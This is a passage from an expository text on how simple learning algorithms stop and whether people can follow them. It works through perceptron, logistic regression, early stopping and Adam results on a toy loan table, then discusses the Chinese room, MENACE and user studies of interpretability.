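The last column shows that the fourth and ninth passes make the rule worse. A learner that stopped at the first pass without improvement would have stopped after the second pass, with a rule that refuses everyone.

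An officer can check the reason for stopping with eight short sums. That reason doesn't explain why the weights are 4, 2 and −2, because many other weights also classify every applicant correctly. If the learner goes through the same table from applicant 8 up to applicant 1, it makes 18 corrections and stops with weights of 4, 1 and −2 and a bias of −2. The decisions are the same, but savings count for half as much, and applicant 4's sum is exactly 0, which is on the borderline.

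### Why the perceptron stops

The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the learner stops if some linear model gets every example right. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof of the version that Novikoff published in 1962. If the bias is treated as one more weight, on a feature that every example has, the perceptron makes at most r²/ρ² corrections. Here r is the length of the longest row of features, and ρ is the margin, the distance from the best possible boundary to the nearest example.

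The proof compares two effects of each correction. The weights 4, 2, −2 and −3 give every applicant a score of at least 1 in the right direction. If we multiply each of the learner's current weights by the corresponding one of these and add the products, every correction raises the total by at least 1, so after M corrections it is at least M.

The learner's weights, meanwhile, can't grow very fast. Each correction adds at most 4 to their squared length (the sum of their squares), because the learner only adds a row when the current weights point away from it or at right angles to it, and the longest row (applicant 2's, with all three features and the bias) has a squared length of 4. After M corrections, the length of the weights is therefore at most √(4M). The total can't exceed the product of the two lengths, which is at most √33 × √(4M). So M is at most √(132M), and there can't be more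 than 132 corrections.

The actual number of corrections was 25, so the bound is loose. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that it also limits the number of passes, because every pass except the last contains at least one correction. But the designer needs the margin to calculate the bound, and usually nobody knows the margin until they have found a boundary that separates the classes. So an officer who asks before the run how long it will take usually can't get a number.

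### A ninth applicant

Suppose the bank adds a ninth applicant, who has a job, savings and no earlier default but didn't repay. Applicant 1 has the same features and did repay, so no rule gets both right, and the learner never stops.

In the eleventh pass, the weights reach 4, 2, −2 and −3 again. The mistake on applicant 9 then changes them to 3, 1, −2 and −4. In every later pass, the mistake on applicant 1 changes them back to 4, 2, −2 and −3, and the mistake on applicant 9 reverses that change.

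Even if no linear model gets every example right, the perceptron's weights stay within a fixed distance of where they started. Block and Levin proved this theorem, and *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (Harks, 2026) explains and extends it. The loan table has only whole numbers, so there are finitely many possible weights within that distance, and a learner that always goes through the rows in the same order must eventually repeat the same sequence of weights.

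If the bank imposed a budget of, say, 100 passes, the learner would stop with weights of 3, 1, −2 and −4, which refuse everybody and make three errors. If it stopped one row later, it would have 4, 2, −2 and −3 and make only one error, on applicant 9. A budget of 1,000 passes would be no better, because every full pass ends with the same weights. The designer could fix this by having the learner store the best weights so far. An applicant refused under the 100-pass budget could follow every correction and still find nothing in the loan data to explain why the learner stopped at the end of a pass.

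### Weights that grow for ever

Logistic regression also learns a linear model, but it turns the score into an estimated probability of repaying, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives 95%. Training aims to minimize a loss that is small when the model gives high probabilities to what actually happened. It usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

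On the first loan table, this has no natural end. The weights 4, 2, −2 and −3 classify everyone correctly. Doubling them changes no decisions but makes every probability more extreme, which lowers the loss. Applicant 3's probability of repaying rises from 73% to 88%, and multiplying the original weights by five raises it to over 99%. The loss can get as close to zero as you like but never reaches it.

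Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the weights. Data are separable if some linear model gets every example right. For such data and a small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ gives the boundary with the largest margin and ρ(t), unrelated to the margin above, is a remainder that for almost all data sets stays bounded. The weights grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of ŵ, wherever the learner starts.

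The examples nearest the boundary cause this. Each example's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so after a while only the examples with the smallest scores matter. For the loan table, ŵ is 4, 2, −2 and −3, and the nearest examples are applicants 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the bank deleted the other four loans, the proportions would approach the same limit. Gradient descent approaches these weights because of how it works, whereas the perceptron stopped at them by luck, as its run in the opposite order shows.

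It approaches them extremely slowly, though. According to Soudry and colleagues, the loss shrinks roughly like 1/t, so halving it takes twice as many steps. The distance from the best direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

The algorithm has no natural end, so the designer has to choose when to stop it. Designers usually stop when the gradient is smaller than some tolerance, which eventually happens because the gradient also shrinks like 1/t. Late in training, making the tolerance ten times stricter requires about ten times as many steps. The extra steps raise applicant 3's score by log 10, or about 2.3, which multiplies the estimated odds that applicant 3 repays by ten. Odds of 100 to 1 become 1,000 to 1, with no new loans in the data. These odds mostly reflect the designer's tolerance, which an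 officer could mistake for evidence about applicant 3.

The weights can keep growing forever even when the data contains a contradiction. *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design* (2026) notes that for non-separable data the loss has a single, finite minimum under a mild condition. The table with nine applicants is non-separable but doesn't meet the condition, because nobody without a job repaid. The learner can keep raising the weight for a job and lowering the bias by the same amount, which leaves the job-holders' scores unchanged and lowers everyone else's. One repaid loan to somebody with none of the three features would end this.

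A penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularization, gives the loss a minimum at finite weights even when the data are separable, as in Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*. The algorithm can then converge to those weights, but the designer must choose the size of the penalty.

### Stopping early on purpose

Regularization means anything that keeps a learner from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Stopping early can do this without a penalty on large weights. If the weights start at zero and the learner takes only a few steps, the weights stay small, as they would under such a penalty.

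*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) matches every stopping time with a strength of L2 penalty and compares the resulting weights. For a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, the two sets of weights differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. This resemblance is fairly loose, so a designer who says that stopping early "amounts to a penalty" is giving only a rough explanation.

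The same paper shows the benefit of stopping early when there are at least as many features as examples, so that the training data are separable even if the outcomes are partly due to chance. As the number of examples grows, a learner that stops at the right time gives probabilities that approach the true ones. If it runs to the limit, its probabilities stay wrong even with more examples, because they approach 0 or 1 for outcomes that were partly due to chance. For a broad class of these problems, the number of examples needed for nearly optimal decisions grows only polynomially if the learner stops early, but exponentially for any rule that fits all the training data perfectly.

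The right time in these theorems depends on the true weights, which no bank knows. In practice the designer watches the held-out data and stops when the results there get worse. A loan officer can grasp this reason at once, but it leaves open which results to watch. Soudry and colleagues trained a neural network to classify small photographs and recorded both its loss and its share of errors on held-out images:

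| Passes through the training data | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Held-out errors | 12.4% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

A designer who watched the loss at these points would have gone back to the network from pass 50, the one with the most errors. The loss rises because the weights keep growing, which makes the network more confident about the images it still gets wrong. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise watching the errors instead. But the errors also rose between passes 100 and 200. A rule that stopped at the first rise would have missed most of the later improvement, so the designer also has to decide how long to wait.

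This advice and the result on probabilities concern different uses of the score, so they don't conflict. If the bank only accepts or refuses applicants, the number of errors matters most, and longer training may well help. If it sets interest rates by the estimated probability of repayment, overconfidence costs money, and the loss is the better guide to when to stop. The officer needs to know what the bank does with the score to judge whether the learner stopped at a sensible time.

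### Faster training, and signs that mislead

Much of the research since then has been about reaching a solution faster. In textbook theory, steps are kept small enough that the loss falls every time. *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* (Tyurin, 2024) proves that as the step size is set ever larger, logistic regression turns into a version of the perceptron that uses all its current mistakes in each update. In experiments with 5,000 images of two kinds, the largest steps led to a perfect classifier soonest, although the loss was higher and fluctuated until then. In a constructed example with two data points, the loss after the first step can be as large as you like, yet the second step solves the problem. Tyurin concludes that neither the loss nor the size of the gradient reliably shows how close the learner is to a solution, although tolerances are usually set on these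 quantities.

For separable data, large steps can also make the loss itself tiny very quickly. According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025), about 1/γ² steps are enough if the learner adapts their size, where γ is the margin. Apart from a constant factor, no method that uses only gradients of the whole data set can do better. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that with a fixed large step size, the number of steps grows only like a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the target loss. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that increasing the step size on a simple schedule reduces the loss similarly fast, without the jumps. On non-separable data, large steps can fail in the same way as the perceptron with the ninth applicant.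 *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) cites a proof that the weights can end up cycling.

Other research is about which classifier the learner has when it stops. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, found that the weights point roughly in the maximum-margin direction quite early, and that only exact alignment takes extremely long. Explaining the result by the nearest examples is therefore roughly accurate for a run of ordinary length, although the guarantee covers only moderate alignment.

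When training stops can matter more with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight separately. Adam's formula contains a small constant, by default 10⁻⁸ in the software library PyTorch, that prevents division by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that when this constant is small enough, Adam first comes close to the rule with the largest margin relative to its single largest weight. Much later, it turns towards the rule that ordinary gradient descent approaches, which has the largest margin relative to the length of the whole weight vector. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t at step t, the number of steps needed to get there grows exponentially as the constant gets smaller.

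Both rules may classify every training example correctly and still treat new cases differently. Fan and Szepesvári found that the late change can make predictions better or worse, depending on the data. For the loan table, the two margins lead to the same proportions, 4 to 2 to −2 to −3, so a bank with only these eight loans would not have to worry about the late change. With other data, "no errors remain" would be true at both times, but an applicant whom the two rules treat differently would get the loan or not depending on how long the bank ran the computer.

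## Whether repeating a procedure by hand amounts to understanding it

A loan officer with a pencil could repeat the perceptron's 25 corrections within an hour and arrive at the bank's weights. This would not by itself show that the officer understands how the learner works, because anyone could do the same by following a sheet of instructions, without knowing that the numbers have anything to do with loans.

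Whether repeating a procedure by hand amounts to understanding it depends largely on what "repeat" means. A person can repeat some procedures only in principle, such as inverting the matrix for 999 features, which takes a billion multiplications.

The officer may also reproduce the bank's decisions but not its weights. If the perceptron goes through the loan table from the bottom up, it makes the same eight decisions but ends with different weights. An officer who worked in that order would confirm the decisions without finding out why savings have a weight of 2.

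How much help the officer has also matters, because following a sheet of instructions is easier than recreating the method unaided on a new table of loans.

### An argument from repeating to understanding

The case for saying that people can interpret whatever they can reproduce goes like this:

1. A learning algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions.
2. A person can carry out each instruction.
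3. A person who can carry out each instruction can carry out all of them and get the learner's result.
4. A person who gets the result by the learner's own steps knows how it came about.
5. Anyone who knows how the result came about understands the procedure.

A learning algorithm must consist of exact instructions, because a computer couldn't run it otherwise. A person can carry out each instruction if it is divided into small enough steps, such as adding two digits. But a person can't carry out a billion steps in practice, so the argument works only for small procedures or for repetition in principle.

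A more serious problem is that "knowing how it came about" can mean knowing which operations led to the result, or knowing why those operations lead to a rule that fits the old loans. Repeating the procedure guarantees only the first, and the second is much closer to understanding. The argument is convincing only if one confuses the two meanings.

### Turing's clerk and Searle's room

When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, a "computer" was still a person, and he modelled his machine on a clerk who reads and writes one symbol at a time. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he reversed the comparison and wrote that a man with "paper, pencil, and rubber, and subject to strict discipline" is in effect a universal machine.

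With enough paper and time, a disciplined clerk could carry out any learning algorithm, including one that trains a large neural network. If being able in principle to repeat a procedure were enough for understanding it, everyone who can follow simple instructions would understand every learning algorithm, and the word "interpretable" would no longer distinguish 1R from a neural network.

The same gap appears in procedures short enough to finish. A clerk could write down 1 as the number and 1 as the step, then repeatedly add 2 to the step and add the new step to the number. The number becomes 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. The clerk can produce any number of squares this way without knowing what a square is. In the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony had dozens of workers calculate logarithm tables for the French state in a similar way, by adding and subtracting according to a plan that a few mathematicians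 had drawn up.

John Searle described a more extreme case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding a language.

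Philosophers and computer scientists have raised several objections:

- The person is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and would then be the whole system but still not understand a word.
- A robot with cameras and limbs could connect the characters to things in the world. Searle answered that the camera's signals would only give the person more symbols to shuffle.
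- The program could simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the person simulating the neurons with water pipes and valves, and saw no more understanding there.
- A rule book that good would be unimaginably large and the answers unimaginably slow, so people's intuitions about the room may be worthless.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for the loan officer, because it concerns whether the machine or the room understands Chinese. Those who say that the whole system understands can agree with Searle that the person inside doesn't, and that is enough to show that someone can carry out a procedure without understanding what it does. Unlike the person in the room, the officer knows what "savings" and "repaid" mean, and so can notice a strange result, though not necessarily explain it.

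### A learner made of matchboxes

In 1961, the British computer scientist Donald Michie built MENACE, a learner that a child can operate, from matchboxes and coloured beads. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes it as a trial-and-error device for noughts and crosses. A program later simulated it on a Pegasus 2 computer. MENACE produces a way of playing instead of a classifier, but it learns from the games it has played, which serve as its examples.

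MENACE has 304 boxes, one for each position in which it has a choice of moves. According to the web page *MENACE*, the machine always plays first, which keeps the number of boxes down. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for the empty squares. The operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, takes out a bead at random and plays on that square. After a win, the operator returns each bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returns each bead with one more, and after a loss the beads stay out.

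At MENACE's third move there are five empty squares, and a new box has two beads for each of them. A single game changes the chances as follows:

| Result of the game | Beads of the colour played | Beads in the box | Chance of the same move next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet played | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| win | 5 | 13 | 38% |
| draw | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| loss | 1 | 9 | 11% |

Michie played 220 games against the machine over two days. According to Martin Gardner's 1962 column in *Scientific American*, after 17 games the machine opened only in the corner, and after 20 it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves to trap it. This worked until the machine learned to deal with them, and Michie gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

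A child who operates MENACE can understand each step and the branching into win, draw and loss. The child can probably also see why the method works, since moves that lead to wins become more likely. This is more than the person in the Chinese room knows. But the corner is a good opening because it leaves the opponent only one safe reply, the centre, and the beads don't show this. The child could operate the machine for a week, watch the first box fill up with beads for the corner, and still not know why the corner is good.

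The rule for losses has a weakness that is also easy to miss. The operator removes a bead from every box used in the game, so a later blunder makes a good opening less likely to be played again. Michie allowed for this by putting four beads of each colour into the first box but only one of each into the boxes for the fourth move. One loss therefore removes a fourth move but makes little difference to the opening. A child can put in the right numbers of beads without knowing why they were chosen.

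Even an operator who made no mistakes would not reproduce Michie's machine, because the draws are random. A second MENACE would end up with a different mix of beads, though it would probably play about as well.

### Knowing the outcome without doing the work

Some researchers treat repetition as necessary for understanding, even if it isn't sufficient. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ask whether people can work out a classifier's answer for a given case and say how a small change to the case would affect that answer. They call these tasks a lower bound on interpretability and argue that a model shouldn't be called interpretable if people can't do them.

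Requiring people to repeat a learning algorithm by hand is too strict a test of whether they understand it. Nobody would sort a million names by hand, but people know that the result will contain the same names in alphabetical order. Even if 1R's table had eight million rows, an officer could still say that entering every applicant twice would double all the counts and leave the rule unchanged. A designer knows that least squares with an intercept always gives an average score equal to the average outcome. If half of the old borrowers repaid and a program gives them an average score of 0.6, the designer knows that something is wrong without redoing the calculation.

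Such knowledge would not let any of these people say which rule 1R will choose or what weight the learner will give to savings. An applicant who suspects an error in the count still needs somebody to repeat it. But the designer who spots the wrong average understands something about least squares that a clerk could miss even after years of doing the multiplications by hand. Guarantees of this kind, such as the guarantee that the perceptron will stop, come from mathematical proof rather than from repeating the procedure.

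### Training a neural network by hand

Neural network training tests both sides of this, because a person can easily do each update by hand but can't do the whole training that way. The smallest possible network is a single unit that adds up weights and turns the sum into a probability, like logistic regression. All the weights start at zero, so the estimate for applicant 1 is 50%. Applicant 1 repaid, so the estimate is 0.5 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the bias and to the weights for a steady job and savings. The weight for an earlier default doesn't change, because applicant 1 has none. An officer could calculate this update by hand in a minute.

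In a network with many layers, the learner also has to calculate how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error. This takes many more multiplications and additions, but the arithmetic is no harder. Turing's clerk could therefore do it by hand in principle, but not in practice. One update to a network with 100 billion weights includes at least 100 billion subtractions, which would take the clerk more than 3,000 years at one per second, and training takes many thousands of updates.

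A computer can repeat the training, but it often produces only a similar network, which may make about as many errors as the old one but treat some applicants differently. Roscher and colleagues contrast neural networks with kernel methods, which add up measures of similarity to the training examples. Training a kernel method can have a unique solution, so people can obtain it again. Roscher and colleagues also point out that the path to a particular solution depends on the training data, so even someone who knows the algorithm perfectly can't tell from it alone where training will lead.

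With the 2026 results on logistic regression and Adam, people can roughly predict the direction of the weights without running the training, but only for linear classifiers on separable data. For large networks, developers can often estimate the overall error of a long training run from smaller ones. This helps them plan the training, but an applicant would learn nothing from it about their own case.

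### Must the intermediate results match?

A person and a classifier can give the same answer for different reasons. Pan and Zhang (2021) therefore propose a stricter standard in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*. They treat the person (A) and the classifier (B) as systems that process information.

If one can observe only the outputs, B is interpretable by A for a case x if the two outputs differ by less than a small amount δ. If one can also observe the intermediate results, these have to match too:

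distance between A's *i*-th result and B's *i*-th result < δ, for every *i*

A may have intermediate steps that B lacks. The degree to which B is interpretable by A is the share of cases in which everything matches.

Suppose an officer would refuse applicant 4, who has a steady job but no savings and an earlier default, and agrees with 1R's rule about everyone else. If we compare only outputs, as the definition does, the rule is interpretable to this officer in seven cases out of eight. But the officer knows that the rule accepts applicant 4 because it looks only at jobs. Since people can understand a decision they disagree with, the definition measures agreement rather than understanding.

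One could reply that A should stand for the officer deliberately applying the bank's rule, not for the officer's own judgement. The officer would then match the rule in all eight cases. But Turing's clerk would also match this rule, or any other, in every case and every intermediate result.

People who understand a procedure very well can also fail the stricter standard. A designer who notices that the first loan table is balanced can calculate the least-squares weight for savings as 2/4 − 1/4 instead of using the formula's 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 3. Both give 0.25, but the designer's intermediate results are 0.5 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0.75, so the designer fails the test even though the shortcut shows insight.

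Pan and Zhang concede that nobody can list all the ways people recognise something, such as a handwritten 4, so in practice they ask a user to judge the features a network learns. Their program trains the network one layer at a time and shows the user which parts of sample images each feature responds to. The user accepts the features that correspond to something meaningful, such as a horizontal line. The program keeps these unchanged and retrains the rest, repeating the process until the user has accepted every feature or finds no more to accept.

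On handwritten digits, this network was as accurate as an ordinary one, at 98.4%. It correctly classified 79% of images slightly altered to mislead it, compared with 71% for the ordinary network. So meaningful features need not reduce accuracy, at least on a simple task. But the user judges one feature at a time, which is closer to Lipton's decomposability than to following a whole process. The user also learns nothing about how training found the features.

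### A thousand people run a classifier

Slack and colleagues paid 1,000 online participants $3.50 each to work through classifiers by hand. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each participant got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in random order. The data were artificial, with features called *a*, *b* and so on, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. For the regression and the network, a form spelled out every multiplication and left blanks for the results.

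Participants first worked out the answer for a case. They then saw the same case with one feature slightly changed and had to give the new answer. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

| Classifier | Right on the given case | Right on the changed case | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
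| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

With a good enough form, people could run the network about as well as the regression on the given case, and the small difference could easily be chance. On the changed case, they did clearly better with the regression, and their answers for the network were no better than guesses. So filling in the form didn't enable most people to predict what the network would do next.

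Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that a computer performs for each case. In one of their trees, one case takes 17 operations and another takes 32. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two classifiers. People consistently failed with the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. No other classifier in the study was that large, so the failures may be due to the number of operations or to something about networks.

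How well people apply rules also depends on what makes the rules complex. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people applied rules about the food and medicine of invented aliens, and newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated terms did. According to Slack and colleagues, more complex rules took longer to apply in Lage's six studies with 900 people but did not significantly reduce accuracy.

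Both teams tested classifiers that had already been trained. Their results suggest that people probably couldn't reliably train even a small network by hand, but don't measure whether people understand a learning algorithm.

### Teaching people what a machine has learned

Michie later proposed a test of learning programs that comes closer to this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises the three grades he distinguished in 1988. A weak learner gets better at predicting. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people, so that they do measurably better than they would by studying the examples alone. MENACE is a weak learner because it gives its operator only beads rather than explicit symbols.

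Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-strong machine learning*, were the first to demonstrate the third grade in an experiment. Their participants couldn't reliably work out a relation from examples, but they could apply a definition of it to new cases once a program that learns logical rules had found that definition. This shows that people can use the result of learning, but it doesn't show that they can do the learning themselves.

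Later experiments measured the effect of machine teaching by a simple difference:

effect = average score after studying the explanations − average score after studying only the examples

A negative effect means the explanations did harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports both positive and negative effects. Three initial trials used noughts and crosses and gave no consistent results. The adults were already too good at the game, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the explanations. The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the "Island Game", in which players take turns to occupy nine territories and win by holding all three on one island or three that have the same resource.

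Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in another 15. During training, half of them saw explanations generated from rules that a program had learned. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 online participants with middling initial scores. In the table below, a pair means two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.

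| Position | The program's rule, in words | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| win in one move | make the winning move | none |
| win in two moves | make two pairs and leave your opponent with none | better (p = 0.028) |
| win in three moves | make one pair, so that you can still win in two moves after your opponent has blocked it | worse (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". Explanations do harm if the rule is too long for people to learn completely, and don't help if applying the rule is as much work as solving the problem directly. They estimate from participants' own descriptions of their play that the online participants could take in about two clauses of a rule and a group of students about four. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, which is consistent with their explanation. But they estimated these limits in the same experiment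 they were trying to explain, and the groups were small, so the window needs further tests.

None of the descriptions explained a three-move win well, yet online participants chose the right move about half the time in the positions they were asked about. In the easier positions, people who explained a move well had nearly always chosen the right one. So a good explanation suggested that someone could play, but people could also play well without being able to explain their moves.

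### Rediscovering a method

Following someone else's rule is easier than finding a procedure oneself. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether people with no programming background would rediscover efficient ways of sorting. Participants arranged fruit by weight, using only a balance that compared two pieces at a time. They also learned to merge two sorted rows by repeatedly comparing the lightest fruit left in each. Nobody told them that merge sort, a standard method, starts with single items and merges them into longer and longer rows.

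The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were near the average. About half of them learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned it after sorting. Within each half, some also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned. Those who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). The explanations made no significant difference to how well people merged or sorted.

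A program compared the order of people's weighings with 24 variants of known sorting methods to identify which ones they used. In the group that learned merging first and saw no explanations, the number of people who used merge sort at least once rose from 2 of 20 in training to 9 in the test. In the group that saw explanations, the number who used quick sort, which the study hadn't taught, rose from 7 of 20 to 13. Quick sort compares everything with one item, separates the lighter items from the heavier ones, and repeats this within each part.

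These figures exaggerate the improvement because the test had eight sorting questions and the training only four, which gave people twice as many chances to use a method "at least once". As a share of all attempts, merge sort rose from 2.5% to 10%, and quick sort from 17.5% to 23.8%. The program also couldn't match between a fifth and a third of the test attempts to any known method. Still, some people seem to have put together a procedure from a part they had learned, which nobody can do by copying. It is unknown whether they could have described the procedure.

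The most recent of these experiments taught people part of a learning algorithm. In active learning, the learner chooses which example to ask about next, usually the one whose answer will rule out the most possibilities. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had people look for a faulty part in an electrical circuit, where the best first test divides the possible faults in half. Participants then applied the same idea to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in an ordered list.

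Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 saw no explanations, 62 saw explanations written by large language models, and 42 saw short ones written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the experts' explanations helped with the circuits by about one standard deviation, but the language models' explanations did not help. This difference comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. Language models acting as judges had ranked the longer explanations above simpler templates from earlier studies, which suggests that a bank shouldn't rely on such a judge to predict whether applicants will understand a description.

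### Questions that a copyist can't answer

Carrying out a procedure from a sheet of instructions shows little more than that a person knows the operations. Recreating the procedure without the sheet is better evidence of understanding, but it isn't conclusive, because a person can memorise the sheet without understanding it, as the man in Searle's Chinese room argument memorises the rule book. The best evidence is the ability to adapt the procedure or predict what it will do in a new situation without running it.

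A bank could test this with 1R. Suppose the officer learns that applicant 5, who has savings but no steady job and no earlier default, repaid after all. An officer who has only learned the steps has to count again, but one who understands them can see that the job rule now makes one more error and the other two rules each make one fewer, so all three tie at two errors and the learner's tie-break decides. The bank could also give the officer faulty instructions to keep the feature with the most errors. An officer who only knew the steps would follow them carefully and return a rule based on savings or earlier defaults, while one who knew why the errors are compared would object.

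By this standard, a designer can understand much of neural network training without doing it by hand. The designer can write the training program from scratch, find a mistake in it, and say roughly what a higher learning rate will do. But if an applicant asks whether they would still be refused if the network were trained again with different random numbers, the designer usually has to retrain it to find out.

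## Learning methods that people can follow, and what they cost

1R comes closer than most learners to meeting all four conditions, but it may be too simple to classify well. Researchers have designed several other learners that people can carry out themselves or take part in, and compared most of them with stronger methods.

### One feature against a whole tree

In 1993, Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading tree learner of the time, on 16 data sets. Both learners trained on a random two-thirds of the examples and classified the rest, and Holte averaged the results of 25 such runs. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average. Two data sets caused much of this gap, which was 3.1 points on the other 14. The table shows seven of the 16.

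| Data set | Always predicting the most common class | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Hepatitis | 79.4% | 76.3% | 81.2% |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

A gap of two or three percentage points in accuracy can be large. For thyroid disease, 1R made three times as many errors as C4, and for breast cancer and hepatitis it did worse than a rule that makes the same prediction for every patient.

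1R did worst on the chess endgame and soybean data sets. Holte suspected this was because most of their features have few values, so a rule can have only a few lines. But the features in the congressional voting data also have few values (yes or no), and 1R nearly matched C4 there. In the end, Holte thought some data sets might simply have one feature that almost determines the class.

1R also doesn't always pick the candidate rule that does best on the test examples. Holte found that if it had, it would have gained 3.6 points on average and come within 2.1 points of C4. A bank couldn't choose a rule this way, because it would have to know which new applicants will repay. But the result suggests that a single feature was often enough, and that counting errors on the training examples sometimes led 1R to choose the wrong one.

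### Naive Bayes: keeping all the counts

1R counts outcomes for every feature but then uses only one feature. Naive Bayes, another old learner, uses all the counts. It calculates how common each class is and how often each feature occurs within each class. For the loan table, this means counting and dividing seven pairs of numbers. One of the eight entries below is redundant because the two class shares add up to 1.

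| | Repaid | Not repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Steady job | 3/3 | 1/5 |
| Savings | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| Earlier default | 1/3 | 3/5 |

Learning ends here. To classify someone, the finished classifier multiplies the shares that apply to them in each column and picks the class with the larger product. Applicant 4 has a steady job, no savings and an earlier default:

- repaid: 3/8 × 3/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.042
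- not repaid: 5/8 × 1/5 × 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.045

The classifier correctly refuses applicant 4, though narrowly, and gets the other seven right. So a learner that only counts can find a classifier that 1R can't.

Everyone who repaid had a steady job, so the product for "repaid" is zero for anyone without one, whatever else is true of them. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds one to the count of each value in each class.

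Naive Bayes meets the condition of a linear order just as 1R does, since it makes the same counts in the same order for any table. But an officer can do all the counting and still see no reason why multiplying the shares should be correct. It is correct only if the features are independent of one another within each class, and the learner never checks whether they are. They aren't in the loan table, where the product implies that one in nine of those who repaid (1/3 × 1/3) had both no savings and an earlier default, when in fact none did.

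With this assumption, the learner needs only 21 numbers for ten yes-or-no features, while a table of every combination would have 1,024 rows, many of them empty. *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon, 2017) compared naive Bayes with looking up past patients who had exactly the same features, using 11 medical data sets with 62 to 768 cases each. The lookup is the best possible method for patients already in the table. For new patients, naive Bayes was about five percentage points more accurate, because the lookup often found few or no matching cases.

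### Fast-and-frugal trees

A fast-and-frugal tree is a linear decision tree in Arbab and Michie's sense, so every question has at least one answer that leads straight to a decision. Laura Martignon and colleagues defined these trees in 2003, as part of research on simple decision rules associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. The methods for building them need only pencil and paper, unlike most methods for learning trees.

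The builder first notes which answer to each question favours repayment, then works out the share of applicants with the favourable answer who repaid and the share with the unfavourable answer who didn't.

| Feature | Favourable answer: share who repaid | Unfavourable answer: share who didn't repay |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Savings | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| No earlier default | 2/4 | 3/4 |

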